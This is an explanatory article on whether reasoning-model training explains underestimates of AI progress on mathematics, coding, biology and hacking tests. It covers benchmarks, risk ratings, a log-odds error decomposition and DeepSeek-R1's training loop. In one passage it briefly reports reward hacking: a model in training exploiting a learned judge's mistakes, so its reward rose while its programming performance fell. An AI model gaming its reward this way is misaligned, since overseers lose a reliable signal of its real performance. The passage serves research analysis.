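# Did reasoning models cause both the general and the dangerous-capability forecasting errors?

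## The question, and what evidence could answer it

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. During training, the model attempts a problem many times, and each success makes similar attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when success is checked automatically, for example by comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running tests on a program it wrote. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first publicly available reasoning model.

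In the months that followed, language models scored far higher than before on tests of mathematics and programming. Scores also rose on tests of biology, chemistry and hacking, where a capable model might help someone do serious harm. Many people had made numerical forecasts of one kind of progress or the other, and many of them had guessed too low. Both errors came to light soon after reasoning models arrived, so they may share a cause in a new way of training that few forecasters had allowed for.

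Reasoning models may explain both errors fully, partly or not at all, and the answer affects how to improve future forecasts. If one change in training surprised everyone, forecasters should watch for changes in training. If biosecurity experts were instead relying on outdated beliefs about what models could do, an easier remedy is to test current models and show the experts the results before asking for their forecasts.

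The dates matter for nearly every argument on the subject:

- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview in ChatGPT and to some developers, along with a smaller model, o1-mini.
- **5 December 2024.** OpenAI released the full o1.
- **20 December 2024.** OpenAI announced o3 as a preview, as Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reported.
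- **January 2025.** The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that anyone could download, and described its training in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).
- **April 2025.** OpenAI released o3.

A model's scores often became public well before the model did. OpenAI published the full o1's results on the day it released o1-preview, almost three months before customers could use o1, and it announced o3 about four months before releasing it. A forecaster in January 2025 could therefore have known o3's headline scores without being able to check any of them.

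### Benchmarks, proxy tests and risk levels

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare models. The score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. One benchmark is AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPQA Diamond contains hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from real projects, and FrontierMath contains very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

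That percentage depends on how the testers run the test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on a set of AIME problems with one attempt per problem, 83% when testers took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000. Elicitation is the general term for how testers draw out a model's best performance, including their choice of prompts, tools, number of attempts and agent software (programs that let a model run commands, read the results and try again). OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

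Dangerous abilities are harder to test because testers cannot ask a model to help make a real pathogen and then see whether it works. They rely instead on proxy tests, which are safe, scorable tests that stand in for an ability they cannot measure directly. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists have also answered the questions, for comparison. A high score suggests that a model could help with laboratory work, but it does not measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it.

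In computer security, the usual proxy is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from hacking competitions. The system card for o1 (OpenAI, 2024), the safety document that accompanies the model, describes these tasks as finding a hidden text string in a deliberately vulnerable system. This might require breaking into a web application, taking apart a compiled program, or defeating weak cryptography. The best-known collection is Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional competitions. A practice system always contains a known flaw and nobody is defending it, so success there shows less than success against a real target would.

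Some forecasts concerned OpenAI's own ratings of its models instead of a test score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four levels. In the two categories that matter most here, the levels were roughly these:

| Level | CBRN, December 2023 | Cybersecurity, December 2023 |
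|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | Helps only with side tasks such as translation |
| Medium | Meaningfully helps existing experts to create a known threat | Makes skilled operators much more productive, for example by saving more than half their time on key tasks |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or enables someone with basic training to create a threat | Finds and demonstrates valuable exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
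| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone to create a known one, or completes the laboratory cycle without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across all software, or plans and executes novel attacks given only a goal |

OpenAI committed to releasing only models rated Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. It also called its estimates of the thresholds speculative. Test results informed each rating, but an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decided it, so anyone forecasting a risk level was partly forecasting that committee's judgement.

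The committee gave o1-preview and o1 the same ratings: Medium for CBRN, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. For o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released in January 2025, OpenAI raised the autonomy rating to Medium and kept cybersecurity at Low. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped the terms Low and Medium on the grounds that they had played no operational part, removed persuasion, and split up the autonomy category. It also redefined High, which for biology and chemistry now means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can no longer reach High by helping an expert create a new threat. o3, released that month, was the first launch under the new rules, and OpenAI judged that it did not reach High in any category.

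### One cause or several

The common-cause hypothesis is that the arrival of reasoning models produced both the general and the dangerous-capability forecasting errors. The strong form is that more than half of each error would have been avoided if no developer had trained a reasoning model. The weak form requires only that reasoning training contributed something to each. Hardly anyone would dispute the weak form for mathematics, and for biology or hacking even a small effect would make it true. The strong form is more interesting because it can fail for one of the two errors alone. It would be false if, for example, reasoning training accounted for nearly all of the error on mathematics benchmarks but only a fifth of the error on virology tests.

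Reasoning training can explain a forecasting error only to the extent that it raised scores by more than forecasters had allowed for. Forecasters commonly allow for some improvement in methods, even when they cannot say what the improvement will be. One way to measure a new method's effect is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the computation for pre-training (a model's initial training on large amounts of text) would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a forecaster had allowed for a tenfold gain from unspecified methods and reasoning training delivered exactly that, it would have raised scores a great deal without causing any error.

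One rival explanation is that experts misjudged the level models had already reached. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent expected models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the comparison, models had already done so. Such mistakes may have become easier to make, because experts' knowledge of models goes out of date sooner when models improve faster. OpenAI noted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

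Agent software and training on material from a particular field might instead have caused most of the errors, especially in hacking, where a task can take dozens of commands. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested o1 before its release, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* includes a small example from biology. When the American testers gave o1 bioinformatic tools, the same model did better on research questions than it had without them, particularly on those about DNA and protein sequences.

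Part of the error may also lie in the record of outcomes. Companies choose which results to publish, and they also write the definitions of risk levels. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that many respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench for fear of scrutiny. Those respondents may have understood what the models could do but misjudged what companies would publish. Nobody could resolve the survey's question about OpenAI's persuasion rating, because that category no longer existed.

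Lastly, forecasters may be cautious by habit, in which case they would have guessed low whatever happened in September 2024. If so, their errors should be of similar size in earlier years and in every field. This explanation is hard to reconcile with forecasts that were too high, and the 2025 survey included some. For example, the median respondent expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score was 80.9%.

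These explanations can all be true at once, and some of them interact with reasoning training. Agent software is of little use to a model that cannot notice a failed command and try something else, and OpenAI said o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes during training. Suppose better software and reasoning training together doubled a hacking score, but neither would have raised it alone. Removing either one would eliminate the whole increase, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

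### Measuring a forecast's error

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing errors across tests. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has changed modestly. One that goes from 89% to 99% has eliminated ten of every eleven mistakes. Log-odds handle this better. For a score p, written as a fraction, let

L(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

so that L is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The rise from 50% to 60% is then worth 0.4, and the rise from 89% to 99% is worth 2.5. The error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast on this scale:

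error = L(outcome) − L(forecast)

A positive error means that the forecaster guessed too low.

Test theory also gives a reason to use log-odds. The mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard statistical model of exams, in which the log-odds that an AI model answers a question correctly equal a × (θ − b). θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is a slope that measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Log-odds therefore rise linearly with ability, exactly for a single question but only approximately for a whole test. The slopes also differ, so an error of 1.0 on a virology test and an error of 1.0 on a mathematics test need not reflect the same gap in ability. Where a model can score by guessing, its score must be corrected for guessing before it is converted to log-odds.

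The total error has three parts. Baseline error comes from misjudging what models could do on the day of the forecast, trend error from misjudging how much scores would rise after that day, and measurement error from how someone tested, reported or defined the outcome. Write B for the true score on the day of the forecast and B′ for the score the forecaster believed. Write F for the forecast, Y for the outcome as reported, and Y′ for the outcome as it would have been under the test conditions that the forecaster had in mind. Then

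baseline error = L(B) − L(B′)

trend error = [L(Y′) − L(B)] − [L(F) − L(B′)]

measurement error = L(Y) − L(Y′)

The trend error is the actual rise minus the rise the forecaster expected. The three lines sum to L(Y) − L(F), the total, because all the other terms cancel.

An invented example shows why the split is useful. A forecaster believes that the best current model scores 20% on a mathematics test and 20% on a biology test, and she predicts that next year's best score will be 50% on each. A year later, the best reported score on each test is 80%.

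| | Mathematics test | Biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Score she believed (B′) | 20% | 20% |
| True score that day (B) | 20% | 33% |
| Her forecast (F) | 50% | 50% |
| Later score, one attempt per question (Y′) | 80% | 67% |
| Later score as reported (Y) | 80% | 80% |
| Baseline error | 0 | 0.69 |
| Trend error | 1.39 | 0 |
| Measurement error | 0 | 0.69 |
| Total error | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In mathematics she knew exactly where models stood but underestimated the year's progress by half. In biology she predicted the year's progress exactly. Half of her error there came from using an old score, and the other half came from assuming a single attempt when the company reported the best of several. A change in training methods during that year could explain the mathematics error but not the biology error, even though the two errors are the same size.

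Real forecasts show gaps of this size. Early respondents to the 2025 survey saw 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, although o3 had already reached 71.7%. That is a baseline gap of about 0.7 in log-odds. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's own testing gave o3 about 25%, while Epoch AI's best figure was 18.7%, so measurement alone produced a difference of about 0.4.

In the SWE-bench case, the 55% figure was out of date because a reasoning model had just beaten it. Reasoning models can therefore cause baseline error if the forecaster hasn't noticed them. Trend error can also have another cause, such as better agent software. Separating baseline error from trend error therefore narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify one. For each baseline error, we need to check which model set the true score, and when.

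Other kinds of forecast are harder to fit into this scheme. When the question is whether something will happen, the outcome is 0 or 1, so its log-odds are infinite. These forecasts are usually scored by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, but a single score is weak evidence because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. A forecast of a date is even weaker evidence of what the respondent believed. Someone who says that models will match the virologists after 2030 presumably thinks they have not done so yet, but may think they are close or very far off. If the first model to match the virologists already existed when that person answered, at least some of the miss must be baseline error. If it arrived a few months later, the whole miss could be trend error.

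### Four tests

If reasoning training produced both errors, general and dangerous-capability scores should both have stayed near the forecasts until about September 2024 and moved away from them afterwards. There is support for this in the general-capability scores. Epoch AI compared several ways of fitting a curve to four measures of progress. For three of the measures, two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. For the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

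One of the three measures that sped up was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Another was the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch cautioned that developers had changed several things in the same few months, and that the three measures are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming.

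Informed people were surprised at the time, too. François Chollet had created a puzzle benchmark on which GPT-4o scored 5%. When o3 scored 75.7%, he called it a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison 2024). But timing is better evidence for ruling out causes than for establishing them. For example, o1-preview cannot explain a virology score that had already passed the forecasts by the summer of 2024, while a score that passed them in 2025 might have risen because of anything that happened in between.

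A more direct test compares models with and without reasoning training. Ideally the two share the same pre-training, as in DeepSeek's experiment, where reinforcement learning alone raised a model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Most comparisons are rougher, because the models also differ in age, size and training data. For dangerous capabilities, the early evidence weighed against the strong form of the claim. NIST reported that o1 performed largely on par with four reference models, three of which had no reasoning training. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best reference model 35%, and the three challenges that only o1 solved all involved cryptography, the most mathematical part of the subject. On the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, o1 did worse than the best reference model, 36% against 46%. However, the version of o1 tested had trouble using tools, and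 the testers warned that a better-adjusted one might have scored higher.

If forecasters erred because reasoning models surprised them, errors should also be smaller among forecasters who knew about these models. Some respondents to the 2025 survey answered before o3 was announced and others answered after. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was well below the eventual score in the first group and somewhat above it in the second. But people learned from the announcement both that the method worked and that the best score had jumped from 2% to about 25%, and either could explain the smaller error. Errors that persist among forecasters who knew about reasoning models are easier to interpret, because ignorance of the models cannot have caused them.

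Finally, the errors should be largest where reasoning training helps most. OpenAI published results by subject for GPT-4o, its earlier general model, and o1, with one attempt per question. On the log-odds scale the gains were very uneven:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 9.3% | 74.4% | 3.3 |
| GPQA physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 1.0 |
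| GPQA biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 0.3 |

The biology gain is about a tenth of the mathematics gain, and it is noisy. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, o1-preview scored higher than the full o1 in biology, 73.7% to 68.4%. If the gains are taken at face value, forecasters who overlooked reasoning models should have missed badly on mathematics and only slightly on biology. Under the rival explanations, habitual caution should produce similar errors everywhere, agent software should matter most on long computer tasks, and outdated knowledge should cause the largest errors among experts who seldom use the newest models. A miss on biology as large as the miss on mathematics would therefore count against the strong form, unless troubleshooting a failed experiment depends on step-by-step reasoning far more than GPQA's biology questions do.

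## How reinforcement learning on reasoning raises test scores

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so the best-documented case comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek began with a model that had only been pre-trained. It trained one version, R1-Zero, purely by reinforcement learning. The main version, R1, also went through several other stages, mostly to make its answers more readable and more useful in conversation.

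### The training loop

R1-Zero's training was a loop of four steps, which ran for 10,400 updates:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A fixed instruction told it to set out its reasoning first and then give a final answer.
2. A program checked the final answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. Following the required format earned a further reward.
3. The program worked out how much better or worse each answer was than the other answers to the same question. This is the answer's advantage.
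4. An update to the model made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Each update drew on 32 questions, or 512 answers.

If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, then

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the answers to that question. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation is 0.433, using the version of the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of answers. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The other cases work the same way:

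| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With 16 answers instead of four, a single correct answer has an advantage of 3.9, so training strongly reinforces a rare correct solution.

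When every answer is wrong, though, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic limit of the method, because the hardest questions are the most likely to produce no correct answer. Practice on easier questions may eventually enable the model to solve a hard one, but it can't learn from the hard question until then.

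DeepSeek chose not to have a second neural network judge the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When DeepSeek did use such a judge, to reward helpfulness, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell. A simple check avoids most of this problem in mathematics and programming.

R1-Zero's training rewarded only the final answer and its format, yet the model began to check its own work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training, and answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At update 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Accuracy improved most on the hardest problems. On a set of competition problems graded by difficulty,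 it rose from about 55% to 90% at the top level, while accuracy on the easier levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

### Better training and longer answers

A reasoning model scores higher partly because training has improved its reasoning and partly because it writes much more before answering. On competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

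The gains from reasoning training and from test-time compute depend on each other, because more compute does little for a model without the training. DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer per problem. The 64 answers are independent, so none can correct an error in another, whereas a reasoning model can go back over what it has written.

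In 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much each source contributed, using a measure called compute-equivalent gain. For a family of models with known training compute, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to a benchmark score. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score and divided this by the compute of the corresponding non-reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about nine times as much pre-training compute, although OpenAI had probably used less than 20% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o.

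The estimated compute-equivalent gains for other tests and models mostly fell between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of around 10. These estimates included two more mathematics benchmarks and a comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", its mode for long reasoning. Epoch attributed the improvement without extended thinking to training and the additional improvement with it to longer answers. The two contributed roughly equally. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

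A little algebra shows why the range is so wide. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute, and a tenfold increase in compute adds s to the log-odds of a correct answer, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(gain in log-odds / s)

A gain of 1.0 in log-odds is equivalent to 10 times the compute if the slope s is 1.0, 27 times if s is 0.7, and about 5 times if s is 1.5. Small errors in the slope therefore become large errors in the result, and Epoch had few data points to estimate the slope from. It could not fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models, and it had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models.

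Epoch also had to guess which models to pair. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. Any other improvement between paired models counts as a gain from reasoning, which would make the estimate too high. Epoch was more concerned that the estimate was too low. Newer models in a family use better methods as well as more compute, so the curve meant to show the effect of compute also includes gains from better methods. This makes the curve too steep and the gain from reasoning look too small.

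Some of the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Epoch assigned to training must come from longer answers, because the model writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Epoch's even split would also change with a different limit on answer length.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough check on the size of the gain without a compute curve. It places 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 1.77, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and o1 scored 2.28. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was larger than the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably trained with considerably more compute than GPT-4o. This supports a large effect, though it again assumes that GPT-4o is the right starting point for o1.

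Epoch judged a tenfold gain similar to many earlier improvements in post-training. Those improvements usually helped on a narrower range of tests, so even a forecaster who had allowed for a tenfold gain could have missed how many benchmarks one method would raise at once.

### Where the gain was small

Epoch also compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models across the benchmarks it tracks. Among benchmarks with results for both models in a pair, reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% and scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. They barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, or on a creative-writing benchmark by Lech Mazur. OpenAI also reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing with o1-preview.

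Epoch's tentative explanation is that developers can train most effectively on tasks with answers that are easy to check. This fits the training loop, since step two needs a program that can check whether an answer is right, and no simple program can distinguish a good story from a dull one. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that training a chatbot to suit human preferences runs into the same difficulty, because people's tastes are subjective.

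But GeoBench doesn't fit this explanation, because a program can easily score a guess by its distance from the true location. Epoch suggested that weak image understanding may have held the models back, and that companies had put less effort into this skill than into mathematics. The analysis by Ho and colleagues offers some support. They predicted each model's GeoBench score from its overall capability, and Gemini models scored higher than predicted while several Claude models scored lower. Companies' priorities may therefore matter as much as the nature of the task.

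There are also counterexamples in the other direction. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another test that uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, o1 and o3-mini both beat GPT-4.5, a model with a reputation for good writing. Epoch thought how easily answers can be checked was probably part of the explanation, but said it was hard to predict how much reasoning would help on any particular test.

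Benchmarks are also a biased sample of tasks. Their designers prefer questions with definite answers, which also suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the share of real work that gains little from reasoning models is probably higher than 10%.

### New ability or latent ability

The training loop can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it, so reinforcement learning may make existing abilities more reliable without creating new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

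Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, one base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the version trained with reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts.

A test of two hard problems shows how this reversal can happen. The base model might solve each problem 1% of the time, and training might raise its success rate to 90% on the first but reduce it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 1% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ = 92% chance of solving each problem at least once, so its average score is 92%. The trained model scores 50%, because it almost certainly solves the first problem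 and never solves the second. Training has made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

A base model might guess the right number by chance in so many attempts. To test for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions on one school-mathematics benchmark. For 24 of the 25 questions that the base model had answered correctly, at least one of its solutions was sound. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. On AIME, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

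Cai and colleagues extended what models could solve, with help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of a model's ability, trained it on the stronger model's worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five small models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

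This agrees with Yue and colleagues more than it contradicts them. They also found that a model could solve new problems after distillation, which is training on a stronger model's written reasoning. In both experiments, the new solutions could have come from the stronger model.

There is still a reasonable case that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek's 671 billion, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. They also cite studies that judged the reasoning as well as the final answer and reached more favourable conclusions. Pass@256 also ignores whether a user can tell which of the 256 answers is correct. A user who can't tell gains little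 from a model that is right once in a hundred attempts, so making that model reliable gives the user something new.

DeepSeek concluded that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions and a reliable checker can bring out. Its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written.

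The dispute over whether reinforcement learning mostly draws out latent ability matters less for forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores than for forecasts in a subject such as biology. Ordinary benchmark scores usually depend on one attempt or a few, and they rise sharply on either view. In biology, if reinforcement learning mostly draws out latent ability, the gain depends heavily on how much relevant knowledge the model acquired in pre-training.

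### Transfer to other sciences

*DeepSeek-R1* provides some evidence that training on mathematics and code also improves performance in other subjects. DeepSeek compared R1 with V3, a non-reasoning model it had built on the same base. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, R1 did better in every subject area, most of all in mathematics, physics and related fields. On MMLU, an easier exam, it also did better in the social sciences and humanities. This surprised the developers, who suggested that long reasoning might help the model understand the questions.

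These results are weak evidence of transfer to biology or chemistry, because R1 was trained on both. Its reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. About 6,800 of the science questions (30.7%) were on biology and about 10,200 (46.5%) were on chemistry. Direct training could account for much of the improvement in those subjects. A cleaner experiment would be to train a model on mathematics and code alone and then test it on biology.

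Software engineering provides a better test, and most of R1's gain in contest programming did not carry over to it. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on real software projects because checking each attempt took too long. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems, R1 scored 65.9% and V3 scored 36.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems from real software projects, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%.

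DeepSeek also trained small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1's training had produced. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9% and the 25% expected from guessing. The contrast is partly due to the small model having started as a mathematics specialist. Still, it suggests that a model can learn to reason well about competition mathematics without the knowledge that hard science questions require.

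### Long problems and remembered facts

If reasoning training helps a model notice and fix its own mistakes, the gain should grow with the number of steps in a task. Suppose a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently. It then completes the task with probability qⁿ. Suppose training teaches the model to fix 70% of its errors, which raises q from 0.90 to 0.97.

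| Steps in the task | Success before | Success after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 12% | 54% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 4.0 |

The same improvement at each step gives a much larger gain on a long task than on a short one. This should apply to mathematical problems and agentic tasks, but not to recall of an isolated fact. If the model never learned the fact, there are no steps to improve, although reasoning may still help it rule out implausible answers.

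DeepSeek's comparison of V3 and R1 mostly follows this pattern. SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart, C-SimpleQA, ask short questions about obscure facts.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench programming | 36.2% | 65.9% | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond science | 59.1% | 71.5% | 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 0.3 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.1% | 0.3 |
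| C-SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% | −0.2 |

Correcting GPQA Diamond for guessing would raise its gain only slightly, to 0.7. A bigger problem is that V3 had already learned from the output of an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model, as Epoch AI pointed out, so the table probably understates the effect of reasoning training. The R1-Zero comparison partly avoids this problem, because DeepSeek tested the model against the base model it was trained from. Recall improved, but much less than mathematics did. R1-Zero gained 2.9 in log-odds on AIME and 0.5 on SimpleQA, where it scored 30.3% against the base model's 20.1%.

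SWE-bench Verified is the clear exception. Its tasks are long, so the simple model predicts a large gain, yet R1 improved no more there than on SimpleQA. DeepSeek attributed this to a shortage of training on such tasks. Gains on agentic work should therefore be large only where developers can build practice tasks with automatic checks and can run them many times. Capture-the-flag tasks in hacking meet the first condition, since a program can compare the recovered string with the correct one. Troubleshooting a virology experiment requires both specialist knowledge and several steps of diagnosis, so without direct training, the gain there should fall between those on SimpleQA and AIME.

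## What forecasts assumed before September 2024

Before September 2024, forecasters mostly made numerical predictions of AI progress by plotting past benchmark scores against each model's pre-training computation or release date, then extending the trend a year or two. Larger training runs had produced better models for years, and the computation used in large runs had doubled about every nine months.

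A trend line of scores against pre-training compute leaves out later stages of training. One drawn against release date includes them indirectly, because newer models benefit from what their developers have learned, but it assumes that methods keep improving at their past pace. A new method that helped more than earlier ones would push scores above either line.

### A forecast from release dates

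*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) still fitted its curves almost entirely to models without reasoning training, although o1-preview had come out five months earlier. It forecast scores on a programming test and a hacking test by the same method, so its two errors are easy to compare.

The method has two steps. First, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model counted among the best only if no earlier model had scored higher. Second, they fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, this time using all the models. If t is the release date, z the rating and y the benchmark score as a fraction, then

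z = c·t + d

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·z + b))

where a, b, c and d are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. Substituting the first line into the second gives

L(y) = a·c·t + (a·d + b)

so the log-odds of success rise by the same amount, a × c, every year. If that amount is 1.0, a score of 20% grows to 40%, 65% and 83% over the next three years.

Every benchmark in this model depends on a single number, the rating. If general ability grows faster than expected, the forecasts for programming and hacking should both be too low. If one forecast is too low and the other too high, something specific to one of the tests must have changed.

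Pimpale and colleagues chose the method after trying six on 38 older models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date, fitted each method to the oldest quarter and predicted the next quarter, then repeated the exercise with more of the data. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Intermediate step | Starting from pre-training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
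| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The combined score did slightly better than the Arena rating, but it needs results on many benchmarks for every model. Training compute was no longer public for most leading models. The researchers acknowledged that some of their test periods lasted only two months, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the method predicts a year ahead.

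They made two forecasts for each of the main tests. For the low-elicitation forecast, they gave 17 models the same simple agent software, which could run commands, run Python and edit files. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. This difference of 1.2 in log-odds is larger than a whole year of progress in the low-elicitation forecast.

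A third test, RE-Bench, consists of machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches the expert baseline. The evaluation organisation METR supplied the scores, and there were no high-elicitation results to fit. The table compares the forecasts for January 2026 with Epoch AI's record of the best results at the end of 2025. The errors are in log-odds.

| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best result | Error of low forecast | Error of high forecast |
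|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 | 1.0 | – |

The RE-Bench error treats 1.67, the researchers' estimate of the highest achievable score, as 100%.

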